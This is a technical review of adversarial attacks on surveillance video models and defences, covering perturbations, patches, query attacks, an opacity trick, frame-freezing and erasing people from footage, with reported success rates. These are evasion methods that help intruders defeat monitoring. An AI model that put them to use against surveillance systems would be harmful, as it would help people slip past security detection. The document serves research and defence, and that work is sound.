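# Attacks on Surveillance Video Models and Defences for Vehicle and Object Detection

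## How surveillance video models work and where they can be attacked

Surveillance video models are machine-learning programs that analyse footage from street cameras, car parks, drones and military sensors. They find vehicles and people, follow them from frame to frame, or recognise events such as fights and road accidents, and they alert a human operator when something matches a rule. Most are object detectors or video classifiers. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A video classifier labels the action or event in a short run of frames (a clip).

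Attackers can mislead surveillance video models. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image could make a trained neural network misclassify it, even when the changes were too small for people to notice. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed such altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that an image classifier still misclassified many of them. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) traces the research from these experiments to T-shirts, posters and flickering lights made to defeat person detectors, trackers and action classifiers.

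### From camera to alert

A surveillance system might use a camera above a car park to alert the owner when a vehicle enters after closing time. The camera captures frames, and an encoder compresses them by discarding fine detail that viewers barely notice and storing most frames as differences from their neighbours. Software then decodes the frames and usually shrinks them. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) resized every frame to 240 × 320 pixels before their video classifier processed it. An attack that relies on fine pixel patterns has to survive every step after the point where the attacker inserts it.

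The detector then returns its boxes, and a tracker links them across frames so that each car keeps one identity as it moves. Errors in detection therefore carry through to tracking. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) measured this effect in a driving simulator by attacking two older detectors (YOLOv3 and YOLOv4) paired with four trackers. Systems built on YOLOv4 held up better, but their score on HOTA, which combines finding objects with keeping their identities straight, still fell to between 25% and 27%. Some of the attacks used a universal perturbation, one pattern of pixel changes added to every frame. Trackers also predict motion and can often bridge a few missed frames, so an attacker who wants a car to disappear has to suppress it for longer than that. How much longer depends on the combination of detector and tracker. Wen, Du and colleagues (2015), in *UA-DETRAC*, found that the ranking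 of complete tracking systems changed considerably when they moved the detector's confidence threshold.

Next, an alarm rule turns boxes into a yes or a no. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compares three such rules for fire cameras:

- take the highest confidence in the image;
- combine the three highest as 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃), so that several weak boxes add up;
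- take the highest confidence after dropping boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image.

Suppose three boxes each have a confidence of 0.4 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Taking the maximum gives 0.4 and no alarm, while combining the three gives 0.784 and an alarm. An attacker who has weakened every box may therefore avoid an alarm under one rule but trigger it under another. If the system dropped boxes smaller than 0.1% of the frame, a person 20 pixels tall in a wide surveillance view could never set off the alarm, because the cutoff in a 1920 × 1080 frame would be about 2,070 pixels.

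Finally, an operator reviews the flagged footage and decides whether to act. The operator can dismiss false vehicle detections but cannot correct missed ones, because a missed vehicle produces no alert to review.

### From thousands of boxes to a few

A detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects. *Faster R-CNN* (2015), a widely used design, places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at every point of a grid of about 60 × 40, which makes roughly 20,000 boxes for a 1000 × 600 image. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that many detectors calculate a box's confidence by multiplying the probability that it holds any object (objectness) by the probability of the class. An objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "car" give a confidence of 0.72.

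Many of the boxes are duplicates. To recognise them, the software computes intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Two boxes of 100 × 50 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression then thins out the boxes. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the procedure:

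1. Drop every box whose confidence is below a set value, the confidence threshold.
2. Keep the most confident box that remains.
3. Delete every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a second set value, the IoU threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes are left to process.

In a face-finding exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), non-maximum suppression reduces 60 detections to 2, one for each face. *Faster R-CNN* applies it between its two stages, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 regions. At test time, it passes only the best 300 or so to the second stage, which classifies them.

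The confidence threshold matters a good deal for attacks. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv et al., 2023) got the best accuracy from the YOLOv8 detector with a threshold of 0.001, which keeps a great many doubtful boxes. An installed system needs a much higher threshold to keep false alarms tolerable. An attacker can therefore hide a car by pushing the detector's confidence in it below that threshold, without erasing the car from the raw output.

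Some newer detectors skip suppression. *YOLOv10* (2024) introduced a training method that makes the step unnecessary, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) describes the same property in YOLO26 and the larger YOLO27 models. Skipping suppression removes the target of attacks that fabricate thousands of boxes to slow that step down, but it does not by itself prevent attacks that lower confidence.

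### Sliding a window over a stream

A video classifier needs several frames at once, so for continuous footage the software slides a window along the stream. It might classify frames 1 to 16, then 9 to 24, then 17 to 32. Sultani and colleagues used 16-frame clips at 30 frames a second, so each clip lasted about half a second. They divided every video into 32 equal segments, averaged the features of the clips in each segment, and trained a small network to give each segment an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Their average video has 7,247 frames, so a segment lasts about 7.5 seconds and holds about 14 clips. Altering one of those clips will usually change the segment's score less than altering all 14, so a single pre-cut clip is easier to attack than a stream.

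With the alarm threshold at 0.5, their method had a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on normal videos, against 27.2% and 3.1% for two earlier methods. It still missed a burglary in a dark scene and raised false alarms over insects near the lens and a crowd gathering to watch a relay race. Low frame rates are another difficulty. Oh, Hoogs and colleagues report in *A Large-scale Benchmark Dataset for Event Recognition in Surveillance Video* that many surveillance cameras record two frames a second or fewer. At two frames a second, a 16-frame clip spans eight seconds, and its motion looks quite unlike the motion in a half-second clip.

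### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a limit, so that a model errs. Let x be the frame, y the correct answer, f the model, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The bound ε keeps the change small. Adversarial training uses the same formula. This defence trains a model on attacked examples that are recomputed as the model learns.

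A toy linear model shows why small pixel changes can be enough to hide a vehicle. Suppose the model takes four pixels with values between 0 and 1, computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.7, and outputs "vehicle" if the result is positive. For the pixels (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), the score is 0.2, so the output is "vehicle". If each pixel can change by at most 0.05, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.75). The score drops by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, to −0.2, so the model no longer outputs "vehicle".

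The effect grows with the number of pixels. A 240 × 320 greyscale frame has 76,800 pixels. If every weight has size 0.01 and every pixel may move by one brightness step out of 255, a coordinated change shifts the score by about 3. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.01, since most of its contributions cancel. Many attack algorithms treat neural networks, which are nonlinear, as roughly linear near a given frame, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights.

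Attacks in the physical world need a different limit on pixel changes. An adversarial patch is a visible, often printable pattern that can change pixels by any amount within a small area but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Adversarial camouflage covers most of an object's surface, such as a car body. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method for making these patterns work outdoors by averaging the loss over many simulated lighting conditions and viewing angles. It also groups attacks on detectors by whether they make objects vanish, create false objects, cause real objects to be misclassified, or slow the system down.

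### Points of attack and levels of access

The first point of attack is the scene. An attacker can paint a car or wear a printed shirt without access to the network, but the pattern must still work despite distance, angle, weather, and the effects of the camera and compression. It may also have to work on several cameras at once.

The video stream can be attacked after the camera captures the scene. An intruder who controls the camera's connection or the recorder can alter every pixel, but could also freeze the picture or replay old footage. A subtle perturbation is therefore worth using mainly where an operator or a tamper check would notice cruder changes. Attacks on the scene and on the stream are both evasion attacks because they change the input to a trained model.

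Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In some cases the poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen sign, called a trigger, appears. Attackers can have an opportunity to poison the data when videos are collected or labelled. Sultani and colleagues gathered their videos by text search on YouTube and LiveLeak, where anyone can upload, though their annotators threw out edited clips. Oh and colleagues paid online workers to draw most of the boxes in their dataset, though the workers took a test first and their work was spot-checked.

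The last point of attack is the supplied model. Developers rarely train from scratch because models usually perform better when they start from pre-trained weights. In *OD-VIRAT* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the best detector scored 75.0 on surveillance frames with pre-trained weights and 66.0 without them. Whoever provides those weights could plant a backdoor in them.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With no-box access, the attacker can't do even this and must compute the attack on a substitute model, hoping that it transfers, or also works on the real one. Papers use these labels differently. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, for example, count attacks built on substitute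 models as black-box and add a "gray-box" level for partial knowledge. A person with a printed pattern facing an unknown camera system normally has no-box access, so white-box results are an upper limit on what that person could achieve.

### How researchers score an attack

The usual score for detectors, average precision (AP), combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, with boxes ranked by confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a test set holds two cars and the detector returns three boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.6. Precision is 100% up to half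 the recall and 67% after that, so AP is about 83. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP. Many papers also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tighter boxes, and a few use the name mAP only for that second average.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. ASR can be high even when average precision (AP) does not fall. For example, if an attack lowers the confidence of every car from 0.9 to 0.3 while all false boxes stay below 0.3, the ranking stays the same, and so does AP. However, a system with an alarm threshold of 0.5 now misses every car.

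Attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as an attempt. A patch that hides a car in 90% of frames would hide it for 25 frames in a row (one second of video) only about 7% of the time if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher, but a per-frame rate is still a poor guide to whether a car can cross a camera's view undetected.

### Surveillance footage and research footage

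Four public datasets give a fair idea of what these models face in use.

| Dataset | Footage | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Security-camera videos from YouTube and LiveLeak | 1,900 videos, 128 hours | 13 kinds of anomaly, and normal activity |
| VIRAT | Mostly rooftop cameras, some from aircraft | 29 hours | 23 event types, boxes on moving objects |
| UA-DETRAC | Road traffic at 24 locations | 100 sequences, over 140,000 frames | 1.21 million vehicle boxes |
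| VisDrone | Drones over 14 Chinese cities | 263 clips (179,264 frames) and 10,209 stills | Over 2.5 million boxes in 10 categories |

Objects in this footage are often small. People in VIRAT's ground videos take up 2.3% to 20% of the frame's height, about 7% on average, and in its aerial videos they are around 20 pixels tall. In VisDrone the camera moves, and *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) lists arbitrary viewpoints, large changes of scale and motion blur as the main difficulties.

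Object size alone greatly affects detection, even without an attacker. The best detector that Ullah and colleagues trained on VIRAT frames scored 97.5 on large objects and 64.9 on small ones. Adding ordinary noise, blur, snow and distortion by computer cut its overall score from 75.0 to 49.0. These scores probably overstate its accuracy, because all eight scenes in the test frames were also among the ten in the training frames.

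The datasets only approximate real surveillance video. Wen and colleagues filmed UA-DETRAC with a consumer camera at 960 × 540 pixels, and actors performed the events in VIRAT's aerial footage. *MEVA* (2020) presents over 9,300 hours of continuous and partly scripted security video. It argues that collections of public clips usually lack ordinary footage of the same scene.

Researchers studying attacks and defences mostly use other datasets. For video classifiers, they usually use UCF-101, a collection of short YouTube clips of 101 human actions. For detectors, they usually use COCO, which has about 328,000 photographs of everyday objects, or INRIA Person, which has about 2,000 pedestrian images from 2005. Nobody seems to have counted the whole field, but Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues list four earlier evaluations of attacks on detectors. None used any of the four surveillance datasets, though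 one included a private video. Three used the photo collection PASCAL VOC, two used COCO and one used INRIA Person.

The gap in difficulty is wide. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues cite an action classifier with 98.69% accuracy on UCF-101, whereas the two classifiers that Sultani and colleagues tried on UCF-Crime were right 23.0% and 28.4% of the time. The models differ, so the comparison is loose. Oh and colleagues report a similar gap in a competition where a few teams classified pre-cut examples fairly accurately but no team managed to find events in continuous video in time.

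It is unclear whether attack results on COCO overstate or understate the danger to surveillance systems. A patch on a distant car covers only a few pixels, and compression may erase it, so the attack could work less well than it does on COCO. But a smaller change to the image can fool a detector that is already unsure about small objects.

### What each kind of study can establish

In digital experiments, researchers alter stored files, which can reveal a weakness in a model and how small a change exposes it. These experiments don't test whether an attacker could make that change in a working system. Simulation lets researchers test one car from hundreds of angles. Filming adds real light and lenses, but usually covers only a few objects in a few places. Poisoning experiments measure how a given amount of tampered training data affects a model, assuming the attacker can get that data into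 the training set.

Benchmarks compare many methods under equal conditions, but a defence that ranks well may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence. A mathematical proof covers every attack within its stated limits, but no others. Standards set out what suppliers should record or test. They do not measure how often attacks succeed. Only field reports cover systems in service, and they miss successful evasions because these raise no alarm for anyone to report.

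## Laboratory experiments that alter the video itself

Since 2018, researchers have tested how an attacker could affect video classifiers, anomaly detectors and object detectors by changing pixels between the camera and the model. Most of these tests used stored files.

### Where a clip begins

Early attacks on image classifiers assumed a fixed picture and plenty of time, which an attacker does not have with live video. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by attacking C3D, a video classifier that reads clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. They assumed that the attacker had white-box access, including access to the training data, and could add a perturbation to the stream by intercepting it or using malware already on the system.

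Computing a fresh perturbation for every frame would be too slow, so the attack used one computed in advance. This perturbation had to be universal, meaning it had to work on footage the attacker had never seen. A neural network called a generator produced a 16-frame perturbation, C3D scored training clips with that perturbation added, and training adjusted the generator until C3D made the desired errors. A cap on the pixel changes kept them hard to see.

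An attacker may know that the classifier reads 16 frames at a time but can't know which frame it starts on. Li and colleagues ran a standard attack on UCF-101 footage cut at 16 different starting points and compared the patterns it added to the same frame. The correlation between two patterns ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, where 1 would mean they were the same. A pattern computed for the fifth frame of a clip is therefore largely wrong if the classifier reads that frame as the ninth.

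Suppose the attacker repeats a 16-frame perturbation, p₁ to p₁₆, along the stream from frame 1. If the classifier also starts at frame 1, it reads p₁ to p₁₆ in the planned order. If it starts at frame 6, it reads frames 6 to 21, which carry p₆ to p₁₆ and then p₁ to p₅, so p₁ is twelfth instead of first. If the window moves eight frames at a time, the next clip starts at frame 14 and carries p₁₄ to p₁₆ and then p₁ to p₁₃.

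An invented example shows how misalignment weakens the attack. Each pattern lowers the score of the true action by 1 point in its intended place and by 0.3 points anywhere else, and the label changes once the score has dropped by 10 points. With perfect alignment, the score drops by 16 points and the attack works. With a start at frame 6, every pattern is out of place, so the score drops by only 4.8 points and the attack fails.

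Repeating the perturbation also makes the problem solvable, because it limits the number of possible arrangements to 16. Wherever a clip starts, its 16 frames contain each pattern once, in the same circular order. Li and colleagues trained the generator on all 16 arrangements, which makes the perturbation slightly less effective at the best alignment but lets it work at the others. In the invented example, patterns that each lower the score by 0.8 in any position would lower it by a total of 12.8 at every starting frame.

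The argument depends on the classifier reading every frame. If the software skipped every second frame, a 16-frame clip might contain the sequence p₁, p₃, …, p₁₅ twice, and the generator never trained on that arrangement.

### Hiding one action and leaving the rest

A perturbation that made a shop's camera system mislabel every customer would soon attract attention. Li and colleagues therefore gave the generator two aims: make C3D misclassify one target action, and keep its labels for all other actions correct. Let T be the training clips of the target action, S the clips of all other actions, p the perturbation, and Q(x) the probability that C3D gives to the correct class of clip x. Leaving out the shifts, the generator minimises:

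λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + p)) over x in T, plus Σ −log Q(x + p) over x in S

The first term shrinks as C3D loses confidence in the target action. If Q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on a target clip, that clip's contribution drops from 2.30 to 0.11. The second term penalises loss of confidence on other clips. If Q falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on one of these, its contribution rises from 0.11 to 0.69. The weight λ sets how much hiding the target action matters relative to leaving other clips unaffected. To handle misalignment, the full version applies the formula to all 16 cyclic shifts of p.

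They tested the attack on UCF-101 and on Jester, a dataset in which paid volunteers perform 27 hand gestures for a camera. Without an attack, C3D correctly classified 96.1% of UCF-101 clips and 90.03% of Jester clips. The table gives the share of target clips that C3D misclassified under attack, averaged over all alignments.

| Action to hide | Perturbation trained for one alignment | Perturbation trained for all 16 |
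|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 57.78% | 79.03% |

Misalignment weakened the attack considerably, but training on every shift recovered most of the loss. The paper's figure of over 80% holds for two of these three actions. Shaking a hand was harder to hide, probably because no other gesture in Jester moves similarly, whereas a hand sliding right looks much like two fingers sliding right.

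The second aim greatly improved accuracy on the other clips. A universal perturbation trained only to cause errors hid 84.01% of the lipstick clips, but C3D then labelled 45.2% of the other clips correctly. When the perturbation was trained with both aims and all 16 shifts, C3D labelled 87.52% of them correctly.

It is doubtful whether that counts as stealthy. C3D's usual error rate on UCF-101 is about 4%, so the attack roughly tripled its errors on actions the attack was not meant to affect. At 30 frames a second, a classifier that starts a new clip every eight frames produces 13,500 labels an hour. An extra 8.6 percentage points of error would make more than 1,000 more of them wrong, although software that smooths scores over time would remove some of these errors. Li and colleagues also concede that a person might notice a label that makes no sense in context, such as applying make-up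 in the middle of a baseball game.

### Simpler changes and fewer frames

On UCF-101, the 16 patterns looked much alike, so Li and colleagues tried repeating a single pattern on every frame. Alignment then no longer matters, because shifting 16 identical frames changes nothing. The single pattern did about as well as the 16-frame version on UCF-101 and hid 84.64% of the "sliding hand right" clips in Jester. It did worse on "shaking hand", where it hid 70.92% of the target clips and C3D labelled only 54.83% of the other gestures correctly. UCF-101 actions are often recognisable from a still picture, and the classifier may barely use motion for them. Recognising a fight or a fall probably depends more on motion, so the Jester results are probably the better guide to surveillance.

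A flickering-colour attack shifts the colour of a whole frame by one amount and varies the shift from frame to frame. For a C3D clip, the attacker has only 48 numbers to choose (three colours in 16 frames), against 602,112 if every pixel can change separately. A uniform tint should also survive resizing better than fine detail does. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz, 2022) describes an earlier white-box attack of this kind on action classifiers, which used coloured bulbs to produce the flicker in the room. In that version, the attacker needs control of the lighting but not access to the video stream.

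Other attacks alter only a few frames, relying on the classifier to combine evidence across the clip. Choosing these frames is difficult. According to *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Wei and colleagues masked frames one at a time to find those that most affected the classifier's score, but this took many queries. Later attacks choose the frames using reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimisation.

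Jiang and colleagues tested how much choosing which frames to alter helps their attack, which pastes patches onto a clip. For a classifier called Non-local trained on Kinetics-400, a larger collection of YouTube clips, choosing frames cut the patched share of the video from 18.4% to 7.02% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, and from 2.71% to 1.03% when any wrong label would do. The benefit was much smaller for most other combinations of classifier and dataset, and in one case the patched share rose slightly. The test used pre-cut clips, so it does not measure whether the chosen frames would work in every overlapping window that contains them, as they would have to in a continuous stream.

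### Attacks that need only the model's answers

Jiang and colleagues studied the hardest version of black-box access, in which the model returns only a label, with no confidence score. Their method covers parts of a video with patches from a second one. To get a surfing clip labelled as billiards, for instance, it uses matching parts of a billiards clip. It starts with patches large enough to change the label, then repeatedly moves, shrinks or removes them, keeping a change only if the model still returns the wrong label.

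In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) assumed that the model also returns confidence scores. They placed a small logo near a corner of the picture, recoloured it to resemble what the model classifies as the target class, and adjusted its pixels until the model's label changed. The ranges below cover three classifiers tested on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 by Jiang and colleagues, and two tested on UCF-101 and the similar HMDB-51 by Tang and colleagues.

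| Attack | Error wanted | ASR | Average queries per clip | Share of video covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, labels only | Any wrong label | 100% | 1,800–2,798 | 0.7–6.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, labels only | A chosen label | 100% | 2,700–8,310 | 7.0–26.1% |
| Tang and colleagues, with scores | Any wrong label | 96–100% | 625–3,314 | 5.2–5.6% |
| Tang and colleagues, with scores | A chosen label | 55–76% | 7,124–11,510 | 4.9–6.1% |

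The method of Jiang and colleagues starts with a successful attack and then shrinks it, so the 100% success rates are largely built in. The area covered is more informative. Changing the label by covering 0.7% of a video exposes a real weakness, but it is much less surprising that a model labels a clip "billiards" when billiards footage covers a quarter of the picture.

Hiding confidence scores slows some attackers down. Both groups tried the same older method, which searches for patches at random. With scores, it fooled C3D on 98% of UCF-101 clips after an average of 214 queries, compared with 26.7% and 6,567 queries with labels only. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own copies of C3D. The 214-query result also shows that an attack on C3D can need far fewer queries than the logo attack's 3,314 when any wrong label will do. Withholding scores is still a weak protection,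 because the evolutionary search of Jiang and colleagues succeeded without them.

Sending thousands of queries is harder against a surveillance system than against an online service that accepts uploads. At 30 frames a second, 2,600 clips of 16 frames take about 23 minutes to play, and the attacker would have to feed in altered versions of one clip for that whole time and read the label after each. A system that reports only alarms might reveal very little. The resulting perturbation would also apply only to that clip. Tang and colleagues state that their attack works offline and tailors each perturbation to one fixed video.

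### Attacks on anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors score footage for anything unusual instead of naming an action, which brings them closest to everyday surveillance. Many are trained on videos labelled only as normal or abnormal, with no labels showing which frames are abnormal. Training often uses the highest score in a video as the score for the whole video. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this shortcut makes the training loss a misleading test of a detector's robustness.

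A detector might give three frames of a burglary video abnormality scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. The loss depends only on the highest score, so its gradient reaches only the first frame. An attack step based on that gradient lowers the 0.90 but not the 0.85, so the video still looks abnormal to the detector. Replacing the maximum with a smoother function spreads the gradient over more frames, but in the paper's tests the resulting attack was still too weak to reduce an undefended detector's performance to zero.

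Nafez and colleagues attack the anomaly score of every frame directly. Their attack adjusts the pixels in small steps along the gradient, raising the scores of normal frames to cause false alarms and lowering the scores of abnormal frames to hide events. Their test collections include UCF-Crime, a set of security-camera videos that Sultani and colleagues gathered. Existing detectors that performed well on clean footage lost much of their accuracy under the attack. The test assumes that the attacker has the detector's weights (white-box access) and a correct label for every frame. A real attacker, such as a burglar, would know when the event takes place but would rarely have the weights.

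Mumcu and colleagues tested a much cruder, no-box attack. They connected a consumer security camera to a Wi-Fi network and disrupted the connection. The video slowed down, froze and lost resolution, then played fast to catch up when the connection returned. They imitated these effects on two standard sets of campus footage, CUHK Avenue and ShanghaiTech, and ran three anomaly detectors on the altered video.

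The detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A disruption of 500 frames, about 17 seconds, lowered the three detectors' AUC on the Avenue dataset from 0.85 to 0.684, from 0.885 to 0.74 and from 0.887 to 0.77. On ShanghaiTech, the only detector that could be tested fell from 0.728 to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

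Two of the detectors predict the next frame or reconstruct the current one, and treat a large error as a sign of an abnormal event. Slowed or sped-up video is hard to predict and causes false alarms. A frozen picture is easy to predict, so the error stays small whatever is happening in front of the camera. In one Avenue video, the researchers timed a long freeze to cover an abnormal event, and the large error that had revealed the event disappeared. A freeze would also hide the event from a human viewer, and software that checks whether the picture has stopped changing might detect the freeze.

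In a subtler test, they assumed that the attacker could edit the stream and repeated one frame in every ten, a change they judged invisible to viewers. AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.831 for one detector and from 0.85 to 0.81 for another. An ordinary bad connection could lower AUC by as much, so an operator would find it hard to tell an attack from a network fault. A detector that can't cope with dropped frames is also unreliable when nobody is attacking it.

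### Making objects vanish from video

Most object detectors process one frame at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to guess where a clip begins. Adding the same perturbation to every frame can be enough, but random-looking noise may be visible if it stays still while people move through it. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) looked for perturbations with a simple structure that would blend into the background.

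They did this by penalising the nuclear norm. Any grid of pixel changes is a sum of simple layers, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The strengths of these layers are the singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A 2 × 2 grid filled with ones needs a single layer of strength 2, so its nuclear norm is 2. A grid with √2 in two opposite corners and zeros elsewhere has the same total energy (the squares add up to 4 in both), but it needs two layers of strength √2, and its nuclear norm is 2.83. Penalising this norm favours broad, regular patterns over scattered specks. For a perturbation δ and a clip of B frames, they minimise:

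−(1/B) · Σ L(x_b + δ) + λ₁ · ‖δ‖* + (λ₂/2) · ‖δ‖²

Here L is the detector's loss on an altered frame x_b, ‖δ‖* is the nuclear norm, and the last term limits the total energy. Both penalties are computed separately for each colour.

They attacked Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, on three sets of fixed-camera footage. On PETS 2009, a surveillance benchmark showing people walking around a campus, the number of boxes after the attack averaged 6% of the original number. On webcam footage of a crossroads in Coldwater, Michigan, it averaged 19%. Three variants of a rival attack left between 63% and 94% of the boxes on PETS and between 34% and 48% at the crossroads. Keeping only the strongest layer made the perturbation even simpler, but left 45% of the boxes on PETS and 42% at the crossroads.

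A box count is a coarse measure because a false box can offset a missing one, and the average doesn't show whether any particular person stayed hidden. "Universal" also means less here than it did for Li and colleagues, because the optimisation uses the frames of the clip under attack. A live attacker would need a pattern that works on frames the camera has yet to film. The authors add that the method is sensitive to its settings and assumes a camera that doesn't move.

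Some attacks work even when the detector makes no mistake. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) exploited a difference in how video players and detectors handle opacity. Some video formats store each pixel's opacity, α, alongside its red, green and blue values. A player blends the pixel with its background, which is black in most players, so the viewer sees α times the stored brightness. Detectors usually discard α and read the stored brightness. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.25, the viewer sees 0.2 and the detector reads 0.8. One file can therefore show a quiet street to a person and a different scene to a detector.

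The test paired ten driving videos for human viewers with ten hidden ones and ran five detectors on the combined files. Yi and colleagues report 100% success, meaning that the detectors' boxes always matched the hidden video better than any other candidate. The average overlap score was 44% with the hidden video and 8% with the visible one. They also tested Open-VCLIP, which matches videos to text labels, on 6,660 combined clips. Its top-ranked label was the hidden clip's 71.56% of the time and the visible clip's 0.06% of the time.

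The attack relies only on the detector discarding opacity, so the attacker needs no access to the detector. It works only in greyscale, and the visible picture can't be brighter than the hidden one at any pixel. Common formats such as MP4 don't preserve opacity, so the attack is more relevant to video files that people submit than to camera feeds. Blending each frame with black before detection would prevent the attack.

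The most direct method is to erase the object. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) used an object detector to find people in each frame, covered each person with background from a recent frame in which that spot was empty, and blended the edges. They tested this on 191 frames, taken two seconds apart, from 28 videos of a road junction in South Carolina. YOLO26 found nobody in 94.48% of the attacked frames at 1280 × 720 pixels and in 88.96% at 1920 × 1080. The rate was lower for Faster R-CNN, between 70.55% and 74.69%, partly because it mistook the same patches of background for people before and after the attack.

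These rates cover only frames in which the detector had found someone and an earlier view of the empty background existed. The researchers used the same detector to select what to erase and to check the result. If an attacker's detector missed a distant pedestrian, that person would stay in the picture, and a better detector on the victim's side could find them. The frames were two seconds apart, so they can't show whether someone would remain hidden while crossing the junction. The researchers also removed only people. A car that had been parked for hours would be harder to remove, since the last view of the empty space might have different light and shadows.

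Speed was a central aim of the study. Processing each frame took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre processor. That is about 6 to 14 frames a second, which is too slow for video at 30 frames a second but fast enough for the many surveillance cameras that record at low rates. A small roadside computer would probably take longer.

Three ready-made programs for detecting edited images did little better than chance, with accuracies of about 50% to 55% on an equal mix of original and altered frames. None had been trained on this kind of edit, and the researchers expect that programs trained on it could do better. Detecting the edit would not restore the missing pedestrian, however. A more robust object detector would not help either, because the altered picture contains no pedestrian to detect.

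### What control of the stream is worth

All of these attacks except the Wi-Fi disruption and the coloured bulbs require the attacker to alter the video that the model reads. Li and colleagues assume interception or malware, and Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the computer beside the camera. Mumcu and colleagues accept such an assumption for models that are open to the public, but write that it "needs further justification" for private surveillance systems. None of the other studies tested the break-in itself.

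Li and colleagues also added their perturbation to clips already at the classifier's input size, so they did not test whether it would survive compression or shrinking. Malware running just before the classifier would avoid those steps too, but it would need deeper access than an intruder on the network has.

Signing the video would expose perturbations as well as replayed or forged footage. A perturbation leaves the picture looking normal, but an operator who looks at the screen can still see the intruder, and so can anyone who reviews the recording. Perturbations are therefore most useful to an attacker where software monitors the live video and people look only after an alert. Erasing the intruder from the video deceives both the software and the operator, but requires far more computing for each frame.

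On a private camera system, the success rates in these studies apply only after an intruder has gained control of the video stream. If the chance of that is 1% and the attack then works 94% of the time, the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.94%. A model that halves the attack's success rate lowers that chance to 0.47%. Halving the chance of a break-in has the same effect and also reduces the risk of replayed and forged footage.

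An attacker who supplies the video, for example by uploading a clip to a sharing site or sending it to the police as a witness, does not need to break in and has time to prepare the file. The opacity trick and the query attacks suit this situation best, although a police portal is unlikely to return a label for each of several thousand test uploads.

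## Laboratory tests of defences for video classifiers

Defences for video classifiers either flag a suspicious clip or try to recover its correct label. Researchers proposed the best-known ones between 2019 and 2024 and tested them on short clips of human actions from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. Most did well in initial tests, but two of the earliest did badly when other groups retested them.

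### Checking neighbouring frames

Consecutive frames of real footage look nearly the same, so a classifier should give them nearly the same answer. A perturbation often breaks that agreement. In *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, Jia, Wei and Cao (2019) classified each frame of UCF-101 videos separately and scored each video by the fraction of frames whose label differed from both neighbours' labels. If one frame in a 40-frame clip is labelled "archery" and the rest are labelled "haircut", the clip scores 1/40. A high score suggests an attack. The check misses perturbations that give every frame the same wrong label, because the score is then 0.

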